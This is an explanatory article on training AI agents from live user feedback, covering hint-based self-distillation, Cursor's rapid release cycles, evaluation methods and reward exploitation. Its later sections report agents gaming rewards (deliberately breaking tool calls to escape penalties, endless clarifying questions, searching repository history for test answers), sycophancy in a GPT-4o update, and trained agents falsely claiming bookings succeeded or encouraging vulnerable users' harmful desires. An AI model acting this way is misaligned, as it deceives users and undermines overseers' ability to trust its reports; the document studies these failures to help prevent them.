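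The judge is told to give +1 if the user says thanks or moves on, −1 if the user asks for a correction or change, and 0 if an unrelated message leaves the result unclear. The agent would therefore earn a reward for failed work if the user reacted politely. The judge is also told to count a tool result without errors as a success, so if the kettle agent refunded the whole order, it could score +1 as soon as the payment system accepted the refund.

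If the next message contains a useful correction, the judge writes a hint of one to three sentences in addition to the score, because a score alone does not show the agent what to do differently. When the customer complains about the excessive refund, the hint might be "Refund only the damaged item." The software adds the hint to the original prompt and rescores the old output, as Kleine Buening and colleagues do with the user's raw message. Training gives the score and the hint equal weight.

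#### Choosing a hint and limiting its effect

The judge writes up to three hints. For each one, the software lists the model's four most likely tokens at every position of the old output, with and without the hint, and counts how many tokens appear in both lists. It uses the hint with the most overlap, because a hint that makes the model favour tokens it would otherwise almost never write can cause extreme changes in log-probability and make training unstable. But a hint that changed nothing would have perfect overlap, so the rule depends on the judge to reject useless hints.

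The software also clips the change in each token's log-probability:

$$\Delta_v=\operatorname{clip}\left(\log\pi(v\mid\text{with hint})-\log\pi(v\mid\text{without hint}),\,-C,\,C\right)$$

With $C=1$, the value used for the assistant, the comma's −3.00 in the earlier example would become −1. Any change in probability by more than a factor of about 2.7 then counts only as much as a change by that factor. In a test on mathematics with tools, half of the responses hit the length limit at the end of training when clipping was not used, compared with a fifth when it was.

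OpenClaw-RL applies this calculation to the four most likely tokens at each position, weighting each by its current probability. In the YES-or-NO example, it could therefore directly raise the probability of ending the answer, even though the model wrote a comma.

#### How quickly the assistant adapted

Wang and colleagues tested the method with simulated users. The language model Qwen3-32B played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher who used OpenClaw for school mathematics. The student wanted answers that didn't look AI-written, the teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and the teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!" None of them mentioned these preferences in their first message. The researchers counted how many sessions it took for OpenClaw's first response to meet the user's preference three times in a row.

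| Method | Average sessions, three users sharing one model | Average sessions, separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (stored memories) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (stored memories) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Mem0 and Cognee leave the model unchanged and add stored information about earlier sessions to its prompt. With a separate model for each user, training was hardly faster than these simpler methods. Training's lead with a shared model may have come partly from each user benefiting from training on the others' sessions. Stored memories make every prompt longer, but a company can correct or delete them more easily than a habit trained into the model's weights.

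Hints helped only when the software chose them well. With a larger model shared by three users, scores alone took 15.8 sessions. Adding hints reduced this to 12.5 when the software chose them by overlap, but increased it to 16.1 when it chose them at random.

All three preferences concerned style, so the test does not show that the assistant got better at mathematics. Rewarding warm phrases can also encourage flattery. Kleine Buening and colleagues' tests of personalization have a similar limitation. In one, a simulated user preferred short, casual answers. After 200 interactions, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's more than 95% of the time, but it compared only style and was instructed not to check facts.

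#### When the next message comes too early

The response immediately after an agent's mistake may contain little information. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) describes an agent that invented a customer's identity details and used them to look up the account. The tool reported only that it could not find the user. The paper's method, HINT, condenses what happened later in the conversation into feedback on the earlier step and then rescores that step, so the correction applies where the agent invented the details instead of asking for them.

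HINT matched or outperformed GRPO on three benchmarks using one-eighth as many attempts. For the kettle ticket, training could likewise use the customer's later complaint about the wrong refund to correct the agent's earlier failure to ask which item was broken, even though the customer didn't object at the time.

### Deciding which feedback should change the model

A single message can contain several kinds of feedback. After the agent refunds the whole order, the customer might write: "I only meant the kettle. Please keep your messages shorter. Do you sell toasters?" Using the entire message as guidance could teach the agent to shorten its replies to everyone or to bring up toasters during refunds.

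Li and colleagues' method, SLIFT, splits such a message into separate points and has the model label each one:

- "Fix" means that every correct response to the original request would have to satisfy the point, such as refunding only the kettle.
- "Spec" means that the point is compatible with the request but optional, such as the preference for shorter messages.
- "Null" means that the point offers no reliable lesson for the original request, such as the question about toasters.

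SLIFT trains two adapters, which are small sets of weights added to an otherwise unchanged model. The first changes the model's default behaviour and learns only from the Fix points, through self-distillation with those points in context and a penalty for other changes in behaviour. The second learns from the Spec points. It reads a new request and the model's draft, then either leaves the draft alone or suggests a specific revision, which the model makes once.

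In 15,000 real interactions, Qwen3-8B labelled 19.4% of the points Fix, 42.9% Spec and 37.7% Null. By this count, fewer than a fifth of the points justified a change in default behaviour. Another language model checked samples of these labels and of those from a second model, and agreed with 83% to 85% of them. The table compares ways of using this feedback to train Qwen3-8B:

| Training | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
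|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 44.5 |
| Self-distillation on the whole reply | 79.8 | 41.8 |
| Fix and Spec points both change default behaviour | 82.9 | 44.6 |
| Fix points only | 84.4 | 47.0 |
| Complete SLIFT | 86.4 | 47.7 |

Letting optional preferences change the default behaviour removed almost all of the gain. The second component also needed training examples of drafts that required no change. Without them, it revised answers that already followed the instructions, which lowered the IFEval score from 86.4 to 72.2.

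The row for the whole reply conflicts with the earlier results. When Li and colleagues reran Kleine Buening and colleagues' method on logged conversations, scores fell on all four measures for both models they tested. One of those models, Qwen3-8B, had improved in the original study. Li and colleagues used a different selection of WildChat conversations, and they trained an adapter with settings chosen to make the method comparable with their own method. These differences may explain the conflict, but a shop could not assume that training on its customers' raw replies would improve its agent. Feng says that self-distillation has taught models specific new behaviours in industry, but that nobody there has a general solution for learning from written customer feedback.

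The comparison also casts doubt on tests with simulated users. A language-model judge rated feedback as fully usable if it was relevant, specific and actionable and explained the problem. Real users gave such feedback in 50.4% of tasks and simulated users in 97.0%. The simulated users in OpenClaw-RL, who kept asking for revisions until they were satisfied, were probably also easier to learn from than real users.

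### Wrong, vague and personal replies

#### Mistaken corrections

If an agent correctly says that a shop accepts returns for 30 days and the customer insists that the limit is 60, rescoring the agent's answer with that reply in context could make the correct number less likely. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) found that chemistry models, when told their answers were wrong, abandoned 22% to 32% of their correct answers but fixed only about 6% of their wrong ones.

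SLIFT might miss such a mistake, because the labelling step receives only the original request and the customer's point. A false claim about the return period could therefore look like a necessary correction. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the user's reply. A shop could include its returns policy there, so the model can check the customer's claim against it before rescoring the answer.

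#### Vague or misplaced complaints

A user who replies only "That's wrong" gives the model little help in finding the mistake. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) compared three kinds of feedback during training. Training with detailed criticism of each step scored 16.11 points higher than GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards, and 5.27 points higher than self-distillation conditioned on a correct solution. The criticism mainly changed the tokens where the reasoning failed and left the correct parts alone.

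Real complaints can still be useful. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise answers from real conversations with and without the user's feedback. With the feedback, the share of revisions that resolved the user's complaint rose from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. However, these figures rely on a language model's judgments, which agreed only weakly with those of human annotators on the real conversations.

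They also tested answers with deliberately inserted errors, where the automatic check agreed well with people. When the large model fixed the error only with feedback, a judge comparing its revisions with and without feedback failed to prefer the corrected one 45% of the time. Tests such as AlpacaEval, which also rely on a judge model, may therefore miss some of what a model learns from its users.

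A complaint may also refer to an earlier answer. If the kettle's buyer returns to a mistake from three messages earlier, pairing each reply with the latest answer could penalize the harmless confirmation that came just before the complaint. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) notes this limitation, and also reports that training on user feedback improved results on one benchmark but not on a harder one.

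#### Preferences that belong to one person

Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The correction helps in answering that user, but it is not a reason to make every pasta recipe vegan. In the real conversations they studied, a language model judged that only 47.9% of the feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

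*Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) keeps such preferences separate by maintaining a description of each user. The model's prompt includes this description both when it first answers and when the software rescores the answer, but it includes the user's next message only during rescoring. Training can thus teach the model to write vegan recipes for users whose descriptions mention a vegan diet. A shop could use the same approach for customers who want short messages, if it kept the descriptions accurate.

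### When harmless replies have harmful effects

Kleine Buening and colleagues found that unrelated replies, such as a multiplication question after a request for an email, produced advantages close to zero. But small effects can accumulate. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeatedly trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 20 harmful requests, all of which it initially refused or answered safely. A simulated user accepted and praised the refusals. The model's compliance rate on a separate set of harmful requests still rose from 31% to as much as 55% when it trained on its own answers. When the unrelated remark "I like owls" replaced the user's feedback, the rate reached 73%.

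Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose the stage of training at which the models scored worst on the safety tests, so these figures show the worst case rather than the typical one. Randomly generated harmless requests did not cause the effect, but some harmless requests that the researchers selected to cause it did. A company that trains on customers' replies would therefore need to test each new version of its model on requests it should refuse, even if every reply in the training data looks harmless.

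## Releasing new versions every few hours to keep data fresh

A company with enough users can replace stale data instead of correcting it. It updates the model once on a batch of live interactions, releases the new version and collects the next batch from that version. Apart from training–inference mismatch, the data is then on-policy, and the trainer needs no importance weights. Cursor has used this approach for Tab, which suggests code as a programmer types, and for Composer, its coding agent.

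### When a suggestion is worth showing

Tab predicts a programmer's next change after every keystroke or cursor movement, and the programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Poor suggestions are distracting. To reduce them, GitHub Copilot in 2022 used a separate model trained to hide suggestions that users would probably reject. Jackson and colleagues instead trained Tab itself with a policy gradient, so that the decision to suggest could draw on what the model had already learned about code.

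In their simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the user accepts with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The average reward is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance and −0.15 for one with a 10% chance. If the rewards were 0.6 for acceptance and −0.4 for rejection, the threshold would be 40%. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether Tab can make more suggestions elsewhere in the code.

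Showing nothing always earns a reward of 0, so the trainer can compare every suggestion with showing nothing, an outcome that a log would normally leave out. But when Tab shows nothing, the data don't include what a suggestion would have earned. If Tab stopped making suggestions in some programming language, later data would therefore contain no evidence that it should start again.

In September 2025, Cursor's Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. At the average rate, Tab handled 25 to 33 million requests in that time. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. For the same number of requests, users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the benefit was mostly fewer interruptions. For example, if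 users had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer edits files and runs commands over many steps, so its success is harder to measure than a press of the Tab key. Jackson and colleagues described its training cycle in March 2026:

1. Software in the code editor records how users respond to the current version.
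2. Cursor's data systems turn billions of tokens from these interactions into rewards.
3. The training software calculates new weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its test suites to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

The whole process takes about five hours. Copying the model to the servers is only a small part of it, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview with Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks. The model takes up about a terabyte, but each training step changes only some of the weights. The software sends just the changes, which can be 20 times smaller than the full model. Sending them usually takes less than a minute, plus a pause of about 30 seconds while the servers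 load the new weights. Cursor and Fireworks developed the method for simulated training and also use it for live training.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions and compare the results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that remain in the code | +2.28% |
| Users who send a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

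These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. The training reward also drew on users' responses, so the first two measures may partly reflect how well Composer learned that reward. During live training, Composer learned to exploit faults in the reward, which Cursor then had to correct.

Jackson and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the data almost entirely on-policy. Live rewards are already noisy enough to require large batches, and off-policy data would make learning harder. It would also make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Suppose customers dislike a support agent's long messages. If the shop makes ten uncorrected updates from the same conversations, the tenth still favours shorter messages, even if the agent's messages are now too short. Fresh conversations would include complaints about missing information.

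Cursor's later announcements focus on other methods. *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes training with hints inserted where the agent made a mistake, much like those in *OpenClaw-RL*, and with 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. It does not mention the live cycle. In July, *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* presented a model that Cursor and SpaceXAI trained jointly on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including real interactions between developers and agents. Such training can use stored records and does not require frequent releases.

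Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company in August, and *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product became Grok Build in November. Neither source shows whether the company still updates a model from live traffic every few hours.

### How much traffic a fast cycle needs

Customers' reactions depend on many things besides the agent's reply, so a single reaction is weak evidence of how good the reply was. Averaging over a batch helps, but the batch has to be 100 times larger to make the average ten times more precise. At two million queries a week, Fin would collect about 60,000 in five hours. A shop with 1,000 tickets a day would collect about 200, and if 2% of its customers left a rating, it would have about four ratings. The shop could wait a month for 30,000 tickets, but it would then update its agent only twelve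 times a year.

Live training also uses hardware poorly. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that it is "pretty inefficient", because the data are fully on-policy and the GPUs sit idle for long periods between very large steps. In simulated training, generation and learning run at the same time, and a step takes 5 to 15 minutes. That allows roughly 100 to 290 steps a day, compared with about five when live training makes one update per five-hour cycle.

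Live training could not have produced Composer from scratch, because people would not have used a bad agent long enough to provide feedback. Cursor therefore taught the model reasoning and tool use in simulations first.

### When feedback arrives after the next release

Composer's users usually responded within an hour of an edit, while the version that wrote it was probably still in service. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work longer in the background and users to return every few hours or less often. Feedback would be rarer but more informative, because users would be judging finished work. But if a task takes six hours and a new version comes out every five, all feedback on such tasks arrives too late to be on-policy.

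A company can lengthen the cycle, but it then makes fewer updates. Cassano's team was shortening the cycle while it looked for stable training settings, but planned to lengthen it again as Composer took on longer tasks.

A short release cycle means training on whatever feedback has arrived so far. This favours quick tasks and immediate reactions. For example, a kettle refund sent to an expired card would count as a success if the customer had not yet noticed the mistake.

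### Trying things out on real people

Policy-gradient training learns from the variation in a model's behaviour, including its mistakes. A bad suggestion from Tab only briefly distracts a programmer. But if the kettle agent refuses 10% of valid refund requests, it has to wrongly refuse real customers in order to learn to stop. Dzhulgakov gave this as a reason to require much more of a model before deploying it to users.

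Some mistakes are also irreversible. A company can reinstall the previous version within minutes, but that does not restore a customer's deleted files or recover money sent to a stranger. The company could limit the agent's random variation to harmless choices, such as the wording of a message, and require a person to approve large refunds.

Such limits also reduce what the agent can learn. If the agent always passes refund requests above $100 to an employee, the shop can't learn from its logs how well the agent would have handled them alone. To find out, the shop would have to test those decisions in a sandbox, or have the agent propose a refund and compare it with the employee's decision. The comparison is safe, but it only measures how often the agent agrees with the employee, not what would have happened after the agent's choice.

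### Judging a version before full release

Estimating a new version's quality from old logs would expose no customers to it, but the estimate has the same variance problem as training with importance weights. Suppose a log of 100,000 tickets has an effective sample size of 100 for the new version. With a success rate of 80%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/100}$, or 4 percentage points, which is too large to detect improvements as small as Composer's. The log also contains few or no examples of new kinds of mistakes. Estimates from logs are more practical for short outputs such as Tab's, because the weights multiply over fewer tokens.

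Companies therefore also use test suites, staged releases and A/B tests.

#### Test suites

A test suite gives the new version a fixed set of tasks and grades the results. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives four reasons why scores on public suites correspond only loosely to real usefulness. The tasks cover too little of what developers do, and the task instructions are unusually detailed. Models may have seen the answers during training. The grading focuses mainly on whether the code works, although developers also care about readability, speed, cost and how the agent communicates.

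Cursor built its own benchmark, CursorBench, from its engineers' real sessions. The median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench. The median instruction is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes one task that consists of an error report and the word "fix".

Realistic tasks still don't include the reactions of real customers, and Cursor's engineers may work differently from other users. Cassano said that models also sometimes recognize a simulated environment and try tricks that earn a higher reward there. ZenML's *Scaling Model Training Through Recursive Self-Improvement and Agent-Driven Research Automation* (2026), a summary of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, describes models that searched a project's version history for the solution. Cursor deleted the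 history and restricted internet access during tests, which made cheating harder but also made the tests less like ordinary work.

Small declines can also go unnoticed. On a test of 500 tasks, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If every release were 0.3 points worse than the last, each could pass a comparison with its predecessor, but after a week of five-hour cycles the total loss would be about 10 points. To catch this, a company should also compare each version with a fixed older one.

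#### Staged release

In a staged release, a company gives the new version a small share of its traffic, perhaps 1%, and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. This limits how many people a bad version can harm. However, if the version deletes a customer's data in one of every 10,000 conversations on average, there is a 37% chance that a first stage of 10,000 conversations will include no deletions. The stage may also end before delayed complaints arrive.

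Releasing a new version gradually conflicts with the need for fresh data. While the new version handles 1% of the traffic, the other 99% of the data comes from the old version and is already off-policy. A company that wants to train mainly on fresh data has to give most of its users a version that few people have tried.

#### A/B tests

An A/B test assigns users at random, so differences in ticket difficulty do not distort the comparison. TestingCatalog's *Cursor debuts CursorBench-3 to evaluate coding agents* reports that Cursor uses controlled live experiments to find cases where automatic scores do not match developers' satisfaction.

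Small improvements require large tests. A common rule of thumb for the number of conversations needed per version is

$$n\approx\frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

where $p$ is the current rate of some outcome and $\delta$ the change to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose 10% of conversations lead to a dissatisfied follow-up, and a new version reduces this by 3.13%, as in Composer's test. The rate falls by only 0.313 percentage points, so the test needs about 147,000 conversations per version. At Fin's volume, this would take about a day. The shop with 1,000 tickets a day would need almost ten months.

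Even a service of Fin's size could not test each five-hour release this precisely. It could test the combined effect of several days' releases, but a bad release would then reach many users before the result was clear.

An A/B test also covers only the outcomes the company measures. Dissatisfied follow-ups become rarer if unhappy users leave without writing, and a faulty edit may remain in the code because nobody checked it. Averages can also hide harm to a minority. If satisfaction rises by 1 point for 95% of customers and falls by 10 points for the rest, the average improves by 0.45 points. The shop would see the harm only if it examined the smaller group separately, which would require a larger test.

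## How agents exploit rewards taken from real use

Training reinforces whatever raises an agent's reward, including behaviour that exploits a mistake in how a company collects or scores its data. For example, Jackson and colleagues describe models that split code into needlessly small functions to improve their score on a measure of complexity. Live training allows more such mistakes than a sandbox does, because the reward also depends on logging software, data pipelines and users. Even when the software works, users' approval is an imperfect measure of whether the agent helped them.

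### Unreliable tools and short attempts

Unreliable tools can teach an agent to keep its attempts short, as they did in the Applied Compute training run that Feng described.

Suppose the kettle agent can handle a ticket carefully, with six tool calls, or quickly, with two. If any call fails, the attempt ends with a reward of 0:

| Method | Tool calls | Solved when tools work | Solved when 10% of calls fail |
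|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6 | 90% | 90% × 0.9⁶ ≈ 48% |
| Quick | 2 | 70% | 70% × 0.9² ≈ 57% |

The quick method is better while the fault lasts, so training reinforces it. Once the shop repairs the network, the careful method is better again, but the agent will keep skipping checks until further training changes the habit.

Live training avoids part of this problem because the agent practises with the tools it will use, but the agent can still learn from a temporary fault. If the shop updates its agent every five hours and the payment system fails for an afternoon, a whole batch of training data may come from the outage.

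### Attempts that disappear from the data

The shop could discard attempts that a fault has spoiled, but this can give the model an incentive to cause faults on tasks it would otherwise fail. For example, Applied Compute's model exceeded the time limit on hard problems, so those attempts were discarded instead of receiving a reward of 0.

Composer learned a similar exploit during live training. Cursor originally discarded examples that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail and thereby avoided the negative reward.

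The policy gradient explains why this works. A discarded attempt contributes nothing to the update, just like an attempt with an advantage of zero. In the earlier example, the agent solves 90% of easy tickets and 20% of hard ones, and the shop uses a baseline of 0.55 for both. The average advantages are:

| | Genuine attempt | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy ticket | +0.35 | 0 | −0.55 |
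| Hard ticket | −0.35 | 0 | −0.55 |

If the shop discards broken calls, the agent does best by attempting easy tickets and breaking its calls on hard ones. As hard tickets disappear from the data, the average reward on the remaining tickets rises from 0.55 towards 0.90. If the shop raises its baseline to match, a genuine attempt at a hard ticket looks even worse by comparison.

A separate baseline for each ticket doesn't solve the problem, because the agent may detect partway through that an attempt is going badly. Suppose it finds the right order half the time. It then solves the ticket 75% of the time, compared with 5% after a bad lookup, for an average of 40%. After a bad lookup, continuing has an average advantage of 0.05 − 0.40 = −0.35, while breaking a call has an advantage of 0. If the agent breaks a call after every bad lookup, those attempts aren't counted, so its recorded success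 rate rises from 40% to 75% even though the share of tickets it actually solves falls from 40% to 37.5%.

Cursor fixed the problem by including broken tool calls as negative examples. This is fair when the agent itself wrote the invalid call, but some failures are outside its control. Scoring every failure as 0 would again favour short attempts, while discarding every failure would encourage the agent to cause them.

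One solution is to choose which interactions to discard using a rule that the agent can't influence. After a network outage, for example, the shop could discard every ticket from that hour, including the ones that succeeded. Timeouts are harder to classify because they can result from slow tools, the agent's choices or both.

### Questions that cost nothing

Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor wanted Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, but the reward never favored a risky edit over another question.

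Suppose an edit earns +1 if the user accepts it and −1 if the user rejects it, while a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so asking a question has a higher expected reward. If the user's answer doesn't improve the chance of acceptance, asking again still has a higher expected reward than editing.

Cursor's Tab model also earns 0 when it shows no suggestion, but that is usually harmless because it can try again at the programmer's next keystroke. A coding agent that keeps asking questions, however, leaves the work undone. Jackson and colleagues report that the rate of edits would have fallen sharply if Cursor had not noticed the trend and changed the reward, but they do not give the new formula.

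### The GPT-4o update

A company can often fix mistakes in the scoring software once it finds them, but a reward that accurately records users' approval is harder to correct when users approve of the wrong things.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic, which means it tended to please users at the expense of honesty or good judgment. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

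The update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

Adding a second reward can change which answer scores highest, even if the main reward stays the same. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 30% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.71 to 0.69. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68.

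OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem:

- Automatic tests on fixed datasets generally gave good results.
- In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version.
- None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but sycophancy was not an explicit part of their testing.

OpenAI released the update because users responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision. Its A/B tests used measures such as thumbs ratings and how much people used the model. The new reward also came from thumbs ratings, so a test that relied on the same ratings was unlikely to reveal flaws in them.

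The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could clearly see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even if the measured results were good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. A later paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, uses a candidate model's responses in a simulated deployment to estimate how often the model will misbehave. The estimates were informative for four releases in the GPT-5 series, though realistic tool results were still hard to simulate.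 Auditors can check such responses for flattery without relying on user approval.

### What happens when approval counts for more

OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the incident how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, isolated the effect of a similar reward at Meta. Users of the company's chatbot could react to a message with a heart, and did so about once per thousand messages. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these reactions, then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight the predictions had in training. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

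| Weight of predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Messages containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.72% | None |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Users often gave hearts at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The chatbot therefore learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly and before the user had finished. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. For every 100,000 messages, the version with the highest weight received about 28 more hearts but said goodbye in about 2,080 more messages.

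The reward model had looked reliable before this experiment. Its scores correlated at 0.95 with the rate at which users gave hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly on hearts. New users who gave more hearts were also more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. A signal can therefore be useful for comparing models but cause problems when a model is trained to increase it.

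*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a general condition for this kind of effect. Sycophancy increases if it is more common among the original model's highest-scoring answers than among all its answers. If 20% of a model's answers are flattering but 40% of its highest-scoring answers are, training that favours high scores will make flattery more common, even though most of the high-scoring answers are honest. The same reasoning explains the goodbyes.

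*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports related problems in Meta's chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the clarifying question that came before it. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore scored wordy answers above clarifying questions. Composer's reward had the opposite effect, encouraging questions because it did not penalize them. Whether an agent asks too many questions or too few can depend on when and how the company measures success.

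The share of positive ratings also varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could predict ratings from the type of conversation instead of the quality of the answer. Nie and colleagues decided that such models were unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning and used them only to help choose good answers for the chatbots to imitate.

Nie and colleagues' main reward model, which learned mostly from trained annotators' preferences, could also be exploited. On real users' prompts, it preferred version 12 to the previous version in 70.7% of cases, above the usual 50% to 65%, but on internal testers' prompts it did so in only 43.7%. In a seven-day A/B test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. They then set a 65% limit on the reward model's preference rate and treated higher values as a warning of overfitting.

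That limit helped them avoid versions that scored well but reduced engagement. Engagement may itself be a poor goal, since a chatbot can hold someone's attention without doing them any good, and the limit doesn't address that.

### Manipulation aimed at a few users

Average ratings can also hide serious harm to a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models to simulate users and rate conversations. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on the conversations with especially positive or negative ratings.

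In one setting, the agent tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the agent admitted the error. The agent learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

In another setting, users told the agent about harmful desires, such as taking drugs again. The researchers made some users vulnerable, so that they rewarded the agent for encouraging these desires, while the others rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the agent learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while still giving the others appropriate advice. This earned the highest reward because each group got the responses it approved of.

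Such behaviour is hard to find with general tests. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 500 would include only about ten of them, and standard test prompts may contain none of the cues that trigger the harmful advice. With this share of vulnerable users, the trained model's scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks were no worse than before training.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies:

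- **More safety training.** They mixed standard safety data into every round. Even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in conversations about users' problems. It did improve the model's benchmark scores, which could give developers false confidence.
- **Filtering.** Another language model removed conversations that it judged harmful. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking task, the agent stopped lying about successful bookings and instead discouraged users from booking, which was harder for the filter to recognize.

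The filter removed flagged conversations without penalizing them, which left a gap similar to the one in Composer's training data. In one version, the researchers used the flagged conversations as negative examples, but this was not a complete solution either, because a penalty can only discourage behaviour that the filter detects.

These experiments show that training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how common it is in real products. The researchers designed situations in which harmful behaviour earned good ratings. They also found such manipulation in larger Gemma models, with up to 27 billion parameters, but ran no tests with real users.

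### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating easier to detect. In a simulation, an agent that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want to get their work done and will object if it goes wrong, so each attempt to exploit the reward becomes "a bug report" that helps Cursor improve its training.

The argument for using real users instead of simulated ones is strongest when users can check the results themselves. A simulated user may accept repeated questions from Composer, but a real programmer will notice that the code is still missing. A simulator may also accept the agent's claim that it refunded the kettle, but the real buyer will eventually notice that no refund has arrived.

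But users' objections help only if they affect the reward. When Cursor discarded attempts with broken tool calls, it also discarded the negative reward for them. Cursor discovered the excess of clarifying questions by monitoring how often Composer made edits. Jackson and colleagues say that increasing the reward leads to a better model if the reward captures what users want, but these cases occurred because it failed to capture that.

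A fault can keep spreading after people notice it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes models that mentioned goblins far too often because of a training reward, not user feedback. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5, but that model had started training before OpenAI found the cause. A company that releases a new version every five hours could likewise train several versions on a faulty reward before finding the cause.

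The hardest cases for Cursor's argument are harms that users like or don't notice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in a sample of 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They used a language model to identify conversations that could give users false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand of the sampled conversations had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs.

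In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, the researchers found that thumbs-up rates were above average for conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms, and for those in which users appeared to have actually adopted false beliefs. The rate was well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. The ratings therefore reflected harm that users recognized, but not false beliefs they still held.

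This evidence is limited because the classifications were imperfect, each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. People who choose to rate a conversation may also differ from those who don't.

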